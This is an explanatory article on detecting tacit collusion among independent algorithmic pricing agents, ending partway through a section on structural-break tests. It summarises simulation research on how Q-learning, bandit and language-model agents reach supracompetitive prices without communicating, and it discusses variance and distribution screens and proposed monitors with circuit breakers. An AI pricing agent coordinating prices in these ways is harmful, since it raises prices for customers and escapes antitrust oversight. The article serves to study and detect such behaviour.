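# Detecting tacit coordination among independent pricing agents: statistical tests, randomised prices and automatic halts

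## What is tacit coordination between pricing agents, and why is it hard to catch?

Algorithmic pricing is the use of software, called pricing agents, to set and change a seller's prices. These agents range from a short rule that matches the lowest rival price to a large language model that generates the next price from a sales history. They are common in online retail. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, cite an estimate that algorithms helped set the prices of roughly a third of Amazon's top 1,600 products by 2015, and a report that prices on the site changed every ten minutes on average by 2018.

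When several sellers in one market hand their pricing to such agents, prices may settle above the competitive level without any communication or agreement. Economists call this tacit coordination, or tacit collusion, and studied it among human sellers long before pricing was automated. According to *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), the law tolerates it among people partly on the assumption that firms acting alone find it difficult, unstable and easy to get wrong. That assumption is somewhat weaker for software that reprices every few minutes and keeps a record of each rival's last move.

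### Cartels, shared pricing services and independent agents

In an explicit cartel, firms talk to one another and agree on a price, and may then use software to carry out the agreement. Bichler and colleagues mention a British investigation into online poster sellers who formed a cartel and used simple pricing algorithms to coordinate their prices on Amazon. The case still depended on an agreement between people, and such agreements tend to leave evidence, including emails, meetings and witnesses.

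In a shared pricing service, rivals all subscribe to one outside company whose software sets or recommends their prices, so one firm's pricing logic governs several supposed competitors who may never have met. Lawyers call this arrangement hub-and-spoke, a term Dorner (2021) uses in *Algorithmic collusion*. The usual example is the American rental market. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) cites work by Calder-Wang and Kim that associates common rental-pricing software, including RealPage's products, with higher rents during economic recoveries. When rivals share a pricing service, an investigator can at least look for contracts and data flows.

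Independent agents leave neither kind of trail. Each seller runs its own agent, which observes only that seller's sales and profits and, usually, rivals' posted prices. "The algorithms definitely are not having drinks with each other," as the computer scientist Aaron Roth puts it in Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*. Coordination between such agents is harder to catch, not least because antitrust law generally requires an agreement.

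The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) summarises Assad and colleagues' finding that in local markets with two firms, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. Bichler and colleagues put the increase in these markets at 28%. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, gives roughly 36% for markets with two or three firms. But margins and adoption dates do not show what strategy the software was following, and the difficulty of tracing a suspicious outcome to its cause recurs throughout the subject.

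The line between a shared service and independent agents is also less clear than it looks. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers two firms that build their bidding agents on the same language model. The firms never talk and may not know they share a model, but their agents can respond alike to the same public data.

### A market with two sellers

Much of the simulation research uses one small artificial market, which owes its prominence to Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two sellers offer one product each. Each product has quality 2 and costs 1 to supply. Customers may buy either product or neither, and buying neither (the outside option) has a value of 0. A differentiation parameter of 0.25 governs how readily customers switch; as it approaches 0 the two products become perfect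 substitutes. Seller 1's share of the customers then follows what economists call logit demand:

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and the final 1 stands for the outside option. Seller 1's profit per period is its margin times its share, (p₁ − 1) × q₁.

The competitive price is the one-shot Nash price, at which no seller gains by changing its own price alone. A seller who raises its price earns more from each customer who stays but loses the customers who leave. These effects balance at p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − q), where q is the seller's own share, which gives a price of about 1.473 for two identical sellers. The monopoly price maximises the sellers' joint profit. A joint owner loses only the customers who buy neither product, so the effects balance at p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − 2q), which gives about 1.925. Any price above 1.473 is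 supracompetitive.

| Situation | Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price | 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.2229 | 0.2229 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.3375 | 0.3375 |
| Seller 1 undercuts the monopoly price | 1.662 | 1.925 | 0.4117 | 0.2008 |

At the monopoly price, customers who still buy pay more, and many others stop buying. About 94 in 100 customers buy something at the competitive price, compared with 73 in 100 at the monopoly price.

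The last row of the table shows why high prices are hard to sustain. If both sellers charge 1.925, either one can raise its profit by 22% by cutting its price to 1.662, the most profitable undercut. The other seller's profit then falls to 0.2008, less than it would have earned in open competition.

Researchers need a common scale for how far a market has moved from competition towards monopoly. The collusion index of Calvano and colleagues does this with profits:

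index = (average profit − 0.2229) ÷ (0.3375 − 0.2229)

An index value of 0 means competitive profit and 1 means monopoly profit. Two sellers earning 0.28 each would score about 0.5. Some papers build the index from prices instead, including *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026), and the two versions are not interchangeable. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) reports that simulated agents in this market had a mean price of 1.646, which is 38% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Two sellers who both charged that price would earn 0.288 each, which is 57% of the way from competitive profit to monopoly profit. The profit curve flattens near the monopoly price, so the early part of a price rise brings most of the extra profit.

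### How patient do the sellers have to be?

Undercutting raises a seller's profit immediately, so coordination lasts only if undercutting also lowers that seller's profit later. In the textbook trigger strategy, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trace to the economist James Friedman, each seller charges the monopoly price until anyone deviates, then charges the competitive price forever. Whether this threat works depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of one unit of profit next period. A seller with a δ of 0.95 values next period's profit at 95% of the same profit today.

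A seller who undercuts gains 0.4117 − 0.3375 = 0.0742 once. In every later period it earns 0.2229 where it could have had 0.3375, a loss of 0.1146, and that stream of losses is worth 0.1146 × δ/(1 − δ) today. Undercutting stops being worthwhile when the losses are at least as large as the gain, which rearranges to:

δ ≥ (0.4117 − 0.3375) ÷ (0.4117 − 0.2229) ≈ 0.39

This condition is easy to meet. Calvano and colleagues gave their agents a δ of 0.95, and sellers who reprice daily or hourly discount the next period even less because it comes so soon. Sellers can often sustain the monopoly price even when rivals react slowly. If the rival needs k periods to notice a price cut, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.39, which a δ of 0.95 satisfies for delays of up to 18 periods.

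The condition shows only that coordination is possible. Under the folk theorem of game theory, sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes, including charging 1.473 forever, which they can sustain at any level of patience. Because the range of outcomes depends on patience, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) builds its model around the discount factor and lets it differ between agents. The calculation also assumes that a seller knows punishment will follow. A learning agent doesn't know this at first, so how such agents arrive at high prices is a separate question from whether those prices could last.

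### Why high prices and parallel prices prove little

Textbook competition drives price down to cost only when the products are identical. In the two-seller market, the competitive price is 47% above cost because some customers prefer one product and will pay a little extra for it. This markup is ordinary market power and involves no coordination.

An outsider also seldom knows the costs. The earlier price of 1.646 signals partial coordination if the unit cost is 1, but the same formula makes it the competitive price if the unit cost is 1.195. It is also the competitive price if the unit cost is 1 and the differentiation parameter is 0.376 instead of the 0.25 the investigator assumed. Even 1.925 would be competitive at a unit cost of about 1.53. An error of a fifth in estimating cost is therefore enough to make a competitive market look suspect or to hide a coordinated one, and real markets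 have many more unknowns than this example.

Prices that move in parallel are also weak evidence of coordination. If both sellers' costs rise from 1 to 1.195 overnight, both competitive prices rise from 1.473 to 1.646, even though each seller considers only its own interest. A common shift in demand can also move prices together. Dorner quotes the American judge Richard Posner on the legal version of this point, that parallel behaviour is as consistent with a market that lets sellers avoid competing as it is with a conspiracy.

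A price cut that follows a rival's cut also doesn't prove coordination. In the example, a seller whose rival charges 1.662 earns the most that period by charging about 1.555, which an observer might call retaliation. Dorner argues that only a cut below that profit-maximising price, which sacrifices profit, is strong evidence of an attempt to coordinate, although he concedes that milder responses can sometimes be enough to keep prices up.

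Economists also disagree about what they are looking for. Calvano and colleagues hold that high prices alone do not prove collusion. They reserve the word for prices sustained by a reward-and-punishment strategy, in which a seller answers a rival's price cut with low prices for a time and then returns to high ones. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, take a similar view. Some high-profit runs in their simulated power market showed signs of coordination, while others gave no clear evidence of it. They therefore also check whether rivals punish a deviation, whether high prices fade when agents have short memories and little patience, and whether deviating pays at first and costs money later. These checks are sensible, but each requires the researcher to rerun or take over the agents, which is easy in a simulation but impossible for an authority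 observing a live market from outside.

### Screens and their errors

The outsider can use data to compute a screen, which is a statistic that marks a market for investigation but proves nothing on its own. A screen's false-positive rate is the share of competitive markets it wrongly flags. Its power is the share of coordinated markets it correctly flags. Raising the threshold for an alarm lowers both, so judging a screen requires both numbers.

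Coordination is even harder to catch when it is rare, because false alarms can outnumber real ones. Suppose that 20 markets in 1,000 are coordinated, and that a screen has a power of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, which most statisticians would call decent. It would flag 16 of the 20 coordinated markets and 49 of the 980 competitive ones, so about three quarters of its alarms would be false.

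The threshold a screen needs depends on how sellers in that market behave when they are competing. Xu and colleagues measured this in the auctions where specialised firms bid to assemble the next batch of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, using 77,684 bids from 39 bidders over 24 days. They calculated residual correlation, which is the correlation between two sellers' prices (here, two bidders' bids) after removing known common causes. Pairs that they treated as honest bid so similarly that a screen needed a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81 to keep its false-positive rate at 5%. Collecting more data did not lower the threshold, because the similarity was real and not a product of small samples. Blockchain auctions differ greatly from retail pricing, so these numbers may not carry over, but a screen for retail prices surely also needs to be calibrated on competitive behaviour.

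### What makes an agent opaque

Tacit coordination would be easier to catch if we could see why an agent chose a price. An agent is opaque when nobody can reliably tell its reasons from its code, its internals or its own explanations.

Even a simple learning agent can be hard to interpret. Calvano and colleagues studied Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run profit of each price in each situation. Their agent chooses among 15 prices and remembers only the last pair of prices charged, so everything it has learned is in a table of 3,375 numbers. An auditor with that table can look up what the agent would charge in every situation, but not why. Calvano and colleagues inferred a reward-and-punishment strategy from the way such agents react to a price cut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso rebuilt the market, examined 1,024 trained pairs and concluded that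 the punishment interpretation does not hold up. If specialists can disagree this sharply with access to every number, access to the code will not settle many cases.

Language models are difficult to check because of their scale and variability. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, describes them as opaque, stochastic and difficult to interpret. The same request can yield different prices, and there is no table to consult. But a language model can write out its reasoning before it names a price. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) notes that this text can in principle be inspected, which was never true of earlier learners. The text may still not reveal coordination.

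Limited access to information also makes coordination hard to catch. An authority may have an agent's complete pricing policy or only part of a price history. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* argues for methods that work with as little information as possible.

The proposed responses are statistical monitoring, randomisation and automatic halts. Statistical monitoring looks for signs of coordination in market prices, an agent's records, or rivals' reactions to a deliberate price change. Randomisation makes prices or their timing partly random, so that agents find it harder to interpret and respond to one another's moves. Automatic halts, or circuit breakers, are preset rules that stop or limit price changes when a measured trigger is reached. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes overseer software that would screen prices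 and then impose rate limits, forced randomisation or human review. Reid and colleagues sketch an online marketplace that watches for matching price rises and suspends the agents involved. Both systems are still designs on paper, and their usefulness depends on how accurately they detect coordination. A marketplace that halts trading based on a test with a 5% false-positive rate will, on average, halt one in twenty of the competitive markets it checks.

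## How do agents that never communicate arrive at high prices?

Researchers have described four routes to high prices without communication. Agents can learn to punish each other's price cuts. Agents that never see a rival's price can still end up charging the same high price. Agents' price experiments can coincide, which makes customers look less price-sensitive than they are. And one seller can reprice faster than another, which raises prices even if neither seller learns. Each route leaves a different trace, so a monitor built to detect one may miss the others. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulations and mathematical models, mostly of simple learning rules rather than language models.

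### Learned reward and punishment

The Q-learning agents of Calvano and colleagues start out with no information about demand or the rival. In each agent's table, the entry Q(s, p) is the estimated long-run profit of charging price p in situation s (the last pair of prices). After each period the agent corrects the one entry it has just used:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [ π + δ × max Q(s′, p′) ]

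Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the resulting situation, and the maximum is taken over all the prices p′ the agent could charge there. The learning rate α is the weight on new evidence, 0.15 in the main experiment, and δ is the discount factor.

The term with δ lets an agent learn from punishment. In the two-seller market, charging the monopoly price forever earns 0.3375 a period, which is worth 6.75 today at a δ of 0.95. Undercutting to 1.662 earns 0.4117 at once, plus 0.95 times the value of the situation that follows. Undercutting looks worse if that situation is worth less than about 6.67, which is only 1.2% below 6.75, so a short and fairly mild price war is enough to discourage it. The agent can learn this without any concept of a threat, from a record that profits tend to be lower after a cut.

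To fill in its table, an agent has to try prices that look bad. In period t, each agent in Calvano and colleagues' experiments chose one of its 15 prices at random with probability e^(−βt), and otherwise chose the price with the highest entry in its table. In the main experiment, β was 0.000004, so two thirds of choices were still random after 100,000 periods and about 2% after a million.

Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions, and nearly every session ran until both agents' preferred prices had stayed the same in every situation for 100,000 periods. The average collusion index was 0.85 in the main experiment and between 0.70 and 0.90 across 10,000 combinations of α and β. The average fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

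Both agents charged the same constant price in only 28% of sessions. In another 37% they charged constant but different prices, and in the rest they cycled, usually between two pairs of prices. A monitor that flagged only identical, constant prices would miss most of these sessions.

Calvano and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that punishment kept the prices up. When they forced one agent to cut its price, the other usually cut too, and both then raised their prices again. They also ran agents that could not use punishment. Agents without memory earned only slightly more than competitive profits, and agents with a δ of 0.35 had an index of 0.16, not far above the 0.12 that would come from rounding the competitive price up to the next available price. But as δ fell further, the index rose slightly, which punishment cannot explain. They suspect that changing δ also changes how fast the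 agents learn. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reject the punishment interpretation altogether.

### When sellers take turns

Real sellers rarely reprice at the same moment, so Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, had two Q-learning agents take turns. Their products were identical and cost nothing to supply, and the cheaper seller served the whole market. Each agent observed only its rival's current price. Because each price lasted two periods, the update rule's estimate of a price's value had three parts: the immediate profit, the next period's profit after the rival had moved, and the highest Q-value available two periods ahead.

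When the agents had few prices to choose from, they often settled into equilibria in which they kept prices high and punished price cuts. As the number of available prices grew, they more often fell into Edgeworth cycles, in which sellers undercut each other step by step until one raises its price sharply and the decline starts again. These cycles were generally not equilibria, so at least one agent could have earned more by pricing differently, but average prices stayed above the competitive level.

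A sawtooth price pattern is not in itself evidence of coordination. Even Klein's competitive benchmark is a price cycle, because patient sellers who take turns setting prices have reason to price above cost. With seven possible prices, that competitive cycle earns each seller about 0.061 a period, compared with 0.125 at the monopoly price. A monitor would have to judge the cycle's average price, which again requires an estimate of costs. Petrol retailing, where price cycles are common, has this problem.

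### The dispute over exploration and training time

High prices might also result from poor learning. An agent that stops experimenting too early may never discover that a price cut would be profitable. Abada and Lambin obtained high prices from Q-learning agents in a simulated energy market, and they attribute many such results to too little exploration. Bichler and colleagues cite later work by Abada and other co-authors in which Q-learning agents that explored enough did not collude. An older simulation by Waltman and Kaymak also supports this explanation. Their agents chose quantities instead of prices, and cut output even more when they had no memory and no concern for the future, so punishment cannot have been the reason.

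Calvano and colleagues answer this objection by measuring how much profit their agents were missing. In about half the sessions of the main experiment, each agent's pricing was the best available reply to the other's. The average profit shortfall across all sessions was 0.2%. The index also tended to be highest when exploration was extensive, although very extensive exploration eventually lowered it. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the objection. But exploration always faded away in these simulations, so they provide little evidence about agents that keep experimenting.

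The way an agent explores also affects the prices it reaches. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that outcomes depended on whether an agent corrected only the entry it had used or all its entries at once. In *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious*, Calvano and his co-authors reply that the difference comes from exploration, and that agents correcting one entry at a time still learn genuinely collusive strategies if they explore at random instead of mechanically.

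A more practical objection is that training takes too long. With mid-range settings, Calvano and colleagues' agents needed 850,000 periods on average to settle, or about 16 years at one price change every ten minutes. *Artificial Collusion*, in *Management Science*, concludes that Q-learning learns collusive equilibria too slowly to matter for the firm's objective. Calvano and colleagues accept that the timescale is an open question, but note that profits start to rise long before training ends, that faster learning methods exist, and that firms can train agents in simulation before using them.

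Training in advance is of limited help because agents adapt to the particular rival they trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained agents with new rivals, the index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20 before recovering. Bichler and colleagues also cite work by Eschenbaum and co-authors in which collusion broke down when agents moved from their training environment to a different market.

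Klein points out that margins at the German petrol stations rose gradually, which hints that the software in this real market was learning. Present evidence from Q-learning shows that agents can learn to sustain high prices, but not that they would learn quickly enough for commercial use.

### High prices without memory

Agents that record only their own prices and profits can end up with high prices, even though they never observe their rivals and so cannot punish them. Banchio and Mantegazza found this among reinforcement learners that ignored their opponents' prices, and traced it to spontaneous coupling, their term for a link between the agents' behaviour.

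Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, explain a related effect in bandit algorithms, which try several options and gradually favour those that have earned the most. Their model has two prices, high and low, which could be 1.925 and 1.473 in the two-seller market. If the sellers choose different prices, the cheaper seller earns 0.368 and the other earns 0.118.

Each agent compares the average profit it has made at each price. Those averages depend on how often the rival happened to charge the same price. Rescale the profits so that 0.118 becomes 0 and 0.368 becomes 1. Two high prices then earn each seller 0.88, and two low prices earn each 0.42. The high price looks better to an agent when:

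0.88 × (share of its high-price periods in which the rival was also high) + (1 − 0.42) × (share of its low-price periods in which the rival was also low) > 1

If the two sellers choose independently, the shares add up to 1, so the left side cannot exceed 0.88 and the low price looks better. If the rival matches each price more than about 69% of the time, the high price looks better, even though undercutting would still be more profitable. Douglas and colleagues call this matching "synchronicity".

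How much matching occurs depends on the randomness in the algorithm:

- **Constant exploration.** If both agents keep choosing at random in, say, 1% of periods forever, they always learn in the long run that the low price is better. Douglas and colleagues prove this for a wider class of persistently random algorithms too, provided that the probabilities with which the agents choose each price settle down.
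- **A trial period followed by a final choice.** After a single random trial round, both agents choose the high price with probability 25%. This probability shrinks exponentially as the trial gets longer.
- **Fading exploration.** Either outcome is possible. With slowly fading exploration, high prices are likely when the rescaled profit from two low prices is less than about a quarter of that from two high prices. In the example the ratio is 0.48, so competition would be the likelier outcome.
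- **No randomness.** Two identical agents always end up at the high price. They start with the same information and make the same choice every time, so they only ever compare both being high with both being low.

The last result does not require identical agents, although it is far from certain without them. This matters because real sellers are seldom identical. Douglas and colleagues tested a common deterministic rule called upper confidence bound (UCB), which picks the option with the highest average profit after adding a bonus for options it has tried less often. When the two agents had different bonus settings, 41% of 73,000 simulated games still ended at the high price. When one agent started up to 99 rounds before the other, 38% of 71,000 did.

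Findings on memoryless agents conflict. Banchio and Mantegazza's agents reach high prices, yet *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) lists them as exploring at a constant rate, which rules out high prices in the model of Douglas and colleagues. One likely reason is that the bandits in that model average over their whole history, while a Q-learner with a fixed learning rate gives more weight to recent periods, so a short run of matching prices can shift its estimates. However, Calvano and colleagues found little effect among Q-learners without memory.

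### Price experiments that coincide

A seller can run sensible price experiments and still misread its customers if its rival is experimenting at the same time. Suppose seller 1 raises its price from 1.473 to 1.925. It loses 73% of its customers if seller 2 keeps its price the same, but only 23% if seller 2 happens to make the same change. A seller that looks only at its own sales would conclude from the second case that its customers hardly mind the increase.

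Klein notes that operations researchers commonly estimate demand as if the seller were a monopolist. Klein cites work by Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt showing that this can make demand look less price-sensitive than it is and so lead to high prices.

Hansen, Misra and Pai found that two UCB agents can bring about such coincidences on their own. In their simulations, which Bichler and colleagues and Klein both summarise, each agent set prices in a market with linear demand and saw only a noisy measure of its own revenue. When noise was low, both agents rated the same prices as promising and tested them at the same time, so neither learned that it could profit by undercutting the other. The two-price model has the same matching problem, but here the agents choose from a full range of prices and the matching makes them misestimate demand.

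Klein suspects that the result is fragile. A similar effect in simulated quantity competition disappeared after small changes to the payoffs. Douglas and colleagues disagree, and argue from their own results that the effect occurs with many algorithms and in many markets. But in their simulations of a market with a competitive price of 3, identical UCB agents learned to charge the maximum price of 10 when demand had no noise, and generally charged less when it did. Real sales data are always noisy, so this route is probably most plausible for products with large and steady sales.

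A monitor would need data from the learning phase to see that the agents' experiments coincided. Once both agents have settled on a price, there may be little price movement left to correlate, and the high price will look right based on each agent's own records.

### Unequal speed of price response

Prices can also rise because one seller reacts faster than the other. In Brown and MacKay's theoretical model, as summarised by Klein, firms commit to software that responds to rivals' prices and choose how often it updates. In equilibrium they choose different speeds, and the slower firm becomes a price leader and the faster one a follower.

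In the two-seller market, suppose seller 1 changes its price once a day while seller 2 responds within minutes, always with the price that earns it the most. Seller 1 can work out that undercutting is pointless, because seller 2 will respond before many customers have switched. Seller 1's best price is about 1.64, and seller 2 then charges about 1.55, both above the competitive price of 1.473. Seller 1 earns about 0.237 and seller 2 about 0.295, both above the competitive profit of 0.2229. The collusion index is about 0.38, although neither seller has punished the other or given up any profit.

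The faster seller answers a price cut to maximise its profit, not to retaliate. The likely signs of this route are that one seller regularly changes its price first and the other follows, and that the faster seller stays slightly cheaper.

Brown and MacKay report high-frequency data from online retailers that are consistent with their model, so this route has some support from a real market. Klein notes that the model's weak point is its assumption that firms have complete information. According to Douglas and colleagues, Brown and MacKay's main proposal is to ban pricing algorithms that respond to competitors' prices. That would remove the follower's advantage, but it would not affect agents that never see a rival's price.

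### Would a seller choose such an agent?

Most simulations give both sellers the same algorithm with the same settings. But a firm can choose its agent, and would presumably prefer one that does well against whatever its rival uses. Carissimo and colleagues model this choice as a game between two designers of Q-learning agents. Each designer picks a learning rate, a constant exploration rate and a discount factor from ten values apiece, which gives a million pairings. They simulated every pairing 40 times over 40,000 periods and scored each designer by average profit, including any losses from its agent's exploration.

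Only one pair of choices was stable, meaning that neither designer could do better by changing its own settings. Both chose a learning rate of 0.12, an exploration rate of 0.278 and a discount factor of 0.22. Prices then jumped around and averaged only slightly above the competitive level. The discount factor was too low for the threat of a permanent price war to sustain the monopoly price, which in this market requires a discount factor of at least 0.44.

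Carissimo and colleagues conclude that steady high prices require designers to coordinate their settings, which they would treat as explicit collusion. This probably goes too far. Their result depends on counting profits during learning, and a firm that trains its agent in simulation loses no profit while the agent learns. They respond that such an agent learns to play against rivals it will never meet, and the re-pairing results give this reply some support. But firms may also take their settings from a textbook or a software supplier, and so end up with similar agents without any contact.

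Textbook advice may even favour the riskier agents. Douglas and colleagues note that constant exploration is wasteful for a seller facing stable demand, because the seller keeps giving up profit to experiment. In their model, the algorithms that avoid this waste are the ones that can reach high prices. Which consideration matters more depends on which algorithms firms use, and Carissimo and colleagues call the lack of that information the greatest limitation of their work.

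A monitor therefore has to allow for all of these routes, with a separate entry for Klein's price cycles:

| Route | What the agent must observe | Does a rival punish a price cut? | Trace expected in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward and punishment | Its own and its rival's last prices, and its own profit | Yes, with lower prices for several periods | High prices, often unequal or in short cycles; after a cut, a brief price war and a gradual recovery |
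| Learned price cycles | Its rival's current price and its own profit | Rivals undercut in turn until one raises its price again | A sawtooth whose average is above that of a competitive cycle |
| Coupling without memory | Its own price and profit | No | Rivals charge the same price more often than chance would predict, then settle on a high one; no prompt reaction to a cut |
| Coinciding experiments | Its own price and profit or revenue | No | Similar price tests at the same times during learning, and little movement afterwards |
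| Unequal speed of response | The rival's price, for the faster seller | No, but the faster seller lowers its price when that pays | One seller regularly moves first, and the faster one follows at a slightly lower price |

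## What do price levels, price stability and sudden breaks reveal?

An authority can collect the prices an agent has charged even if it cannot read the agent's reasoning. The oldest screens for collusion require little more than this price history. They flag prices that are unusually high or stable, or whose pattern changes suddenly. Economists designed most of these screens to catch cartels run by people, and learning agents do not always produce the same price patterns.

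### Steady prices

Cartel members find it awkward to renegotiate, so they tend to hold their price through cost changes that would move a competitive one. The variance screen looks for this steadiness with the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the price ÷ average price

A market looks suspicious if its prices have a low coefficient of variation and a high average, compared with similar markets or with another period in the same market.

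In *A Variance Screen for Collusion*, Abrantes-Metz, Froeb, Geweke and Taylor (2006) based their screen on a conspiracy in which suppliers of frozen perch rigged their bids to the US military. When the conspiracy collapsed, the average price fell by 16% and the standard deviation rose by more than 200%, so the coefficient of variation rose to at least 3.6 times its earlier value. They then looked for clusters of petrol stations with unusually steady prices around Louisville, Kentucky, between 1996 and 2002, and found none. According to *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation* (2026), Andreoli-Versbach and Franck found that infrequent, large price changes could help Italian petrol retailers to coordinate, which offers some support for the idea behind the screen.

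Sellers can produce this pattern even if they adjust their prices to every cost change. Suppose the unit cost in the two-seller market alternates between 1 and 1.195. The competitive price then alternates between 1.473 and 1.646, which gives a coefficient of variation of 5.5%. The monopoly price moves only between 1.925 and 1.982, which gives 1.5%. A joint owner passes on less of the cost increase because more of its customers would respond by buying nothing. With other demand curves, the difference can shrink or reverse.

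If costs and demand never change, the screen can't distinguish coordinated sellers from competitive ones, because competitive sellers have no reason to change their prices either. Costs and demand are constant in the main simulations of Calvano and colleagues. Perfectly competitive sellers in that market would always charge 1.473, but about a third of the trained pairs cycled between prices, so the coordinated pairs would look less steady than the competitive ones.

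Real coordination can also produce regular movement. In *Coordination and price leadership in an unregulated environment*, Tveito (2019) followed almost all Norwegian petrol stations for 13.5 years and describes how the largest chain led the market from irregular price jumps to a regular pattern with higher margins. Prices became more predictable but not constant, so a screen for rigid prices could easily miss the change.

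The perch comparison also relied on a competitive period after the conspiracy ended. If agents have set the prices since a market opened, there may be no such period. An authority can compare the market with others, as in Louisville, but sellers in those markets may use similar agents.

### Prices that fall when demand rises

Two coordinating sellers may have to lower their prices when demand is strong, the opposite of what customers usually expect, because a boom is when undercutting is most tempting. The economists Rotemberg and Saloner made this argument in 1986.

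Two sellers offer identical products that cost nothing to supply. Customers buy 3 − p units in a boom and 2 − p in a slump, where p is the lower of the two prices, and each state is equally likely in every period. The monopoly price is 1.50 in a boom and 1.00 in a slump. A seller that slightly undercuts the other takes the whole market for one period, after which both charge zero forever. If the discount factor is above about 0.58, this threat sustains the monopoly price in both states. At 0.55 it still sustains 1.00 in a slump, but the highest price it can sustain in a boom is about 0.68, so the sellers' most profitable sustainable price is lower when demand is higher.

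Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, tested how Q-learning agents respond to changes in demand. Two agents sold identical products, and each saw the current level of demand and past prices before setting its own price. Patient agents mostly learned to charge the same high price in booms and slumps. Agents with a medium discount factor mostly learned to charge nearly the competitive price in booms and keep prices relatively high in slumps. This earned them significantly more than rigid pricing.

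The variance screen can easily detect the patient pair. The less patient pair is harder to detect because its prices vary widely and look close to competitive during a boom. Lower prices in a boom do not prove coordination, since a seasonal fall in costs could have the same effect.

Price patterns also depend on what the agents know. When only one of Ye's agents could see demand, the other mistook the informed agent's low prices in booms for undercutting, and the resulting price wars kept prices low in both booms and slumps. If neither agent can see demand, each has to guess whether weak results come from a rival's behaviour or a slump, so coordination can include occasional price wars even when nobody has deviated. Ye cites later simulations by Calvano and colleagues in which Q-learners adopted strategies much like this. Coordinated prices may therefore stay flat, fall in booms or collapse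 in occasional price wars, and an outsider seldom knows which to expect.

### Comparing whole distributions of prices

An average and a standard deviation leave out most of the information in a price history, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses more of it. For each possible price, the test calculates the share of observations at or below that price in each of two samples. The test statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. If one agent charges 1.60 or less in 90% of periods and another does so in 40%, the statistic is at least 0.5.

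Carissimo and colleagues propose using this test to compare real prices with prices from simulated Q-learners. Their competing designers chose agents that keep experimenting, so the researchers expect competitive prices to be noisy, near the bottom of the price range and similar for both sellers. Noisy but dissimilar prices would suggest a pair of settings that competing designers would not have chosen. The researchers would also count clean cycles and steady prices, even low ones, as evidence against independent design.

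This test will probably raise too many false alarms outside the simulation. A seller who knows its costs and customers well doesn't need to experiment, and in a quiet market it may simply charge the competitive price every day. The test also requires a reliable estimate of the bottom of the price range, which again means knowing costs. The simulated comparison prices come from one family of algorithms, but an opaque agent could use an algorithm from any family.

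Hespanhol and Aswani (2020), in *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments*, avoid assuming a particular algorithm. Their regulator sees only prices and a measure of outside demand shocks:

1. The regulator fits profit functions that bring the observed prices as close as possible to a one-shot Nash equilibrium.
2. For each period, it records a residual, which measures how far the prices still are from equilibrium.
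3. It compares the residuals with an exponential distribution, in which small departures are common and large ones rare. If the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions exceeds a threshold, it rejects competition.

Allowing for small departures from equilibrium matters because real sellers make mistakes. According to Hespanhol and Aswani, tests that require perfect equilibrium generally produce too many false positives.

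In Hespanhol and Aswani's simulated market with two sellers, the test correctly accepted competition at every sample size from 10 to 500. With 50 observations, the gap was 0.089, below the threshold of 0.150. When the sellers maximised joint profit, the test missed the collusion with 10 observations but detected it with 20 or more. The gap with 50 observations was then 0.301. These results are encouraging, but each comes from a single run, so they don't establish the test's false-positive rate or power. The colluding sellers also charged full joint-profit prices, whereas learning agents often settle between competitive and joint-profit prices. Hespanhol and Aswani leave agents that learn to collude for future work.

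The test could also wrongly flag learning agents that are competing. Carissimo and colleagues' competitive pair chose a random price in 28% of periods. Such frequent, large departures from equilibrium may not fit an exponential distribution, which could lead the test to flag the pair.

### Sudden breaks in the German petrol market

If nobody knows when sellers adopted pricing agents, a sudden change in how their prices behave may supply the date. A structural-break test tries every week as a possible dividing line. For each week it fits one model to the whole record and then fits the model separately before and after that week. It then computes:

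F = [ (S₀ − S₁)/k ] ÷ [ S₁/(n − 2k) ]

S₀ is the sum of squared errors from the single model, S₁ is the sum from the two separate models, n is the number of observations and k is the number of coefficients in the model. A large F means splitting the record greatly improves the fit. The week with the highest F is the best candidate for a break.

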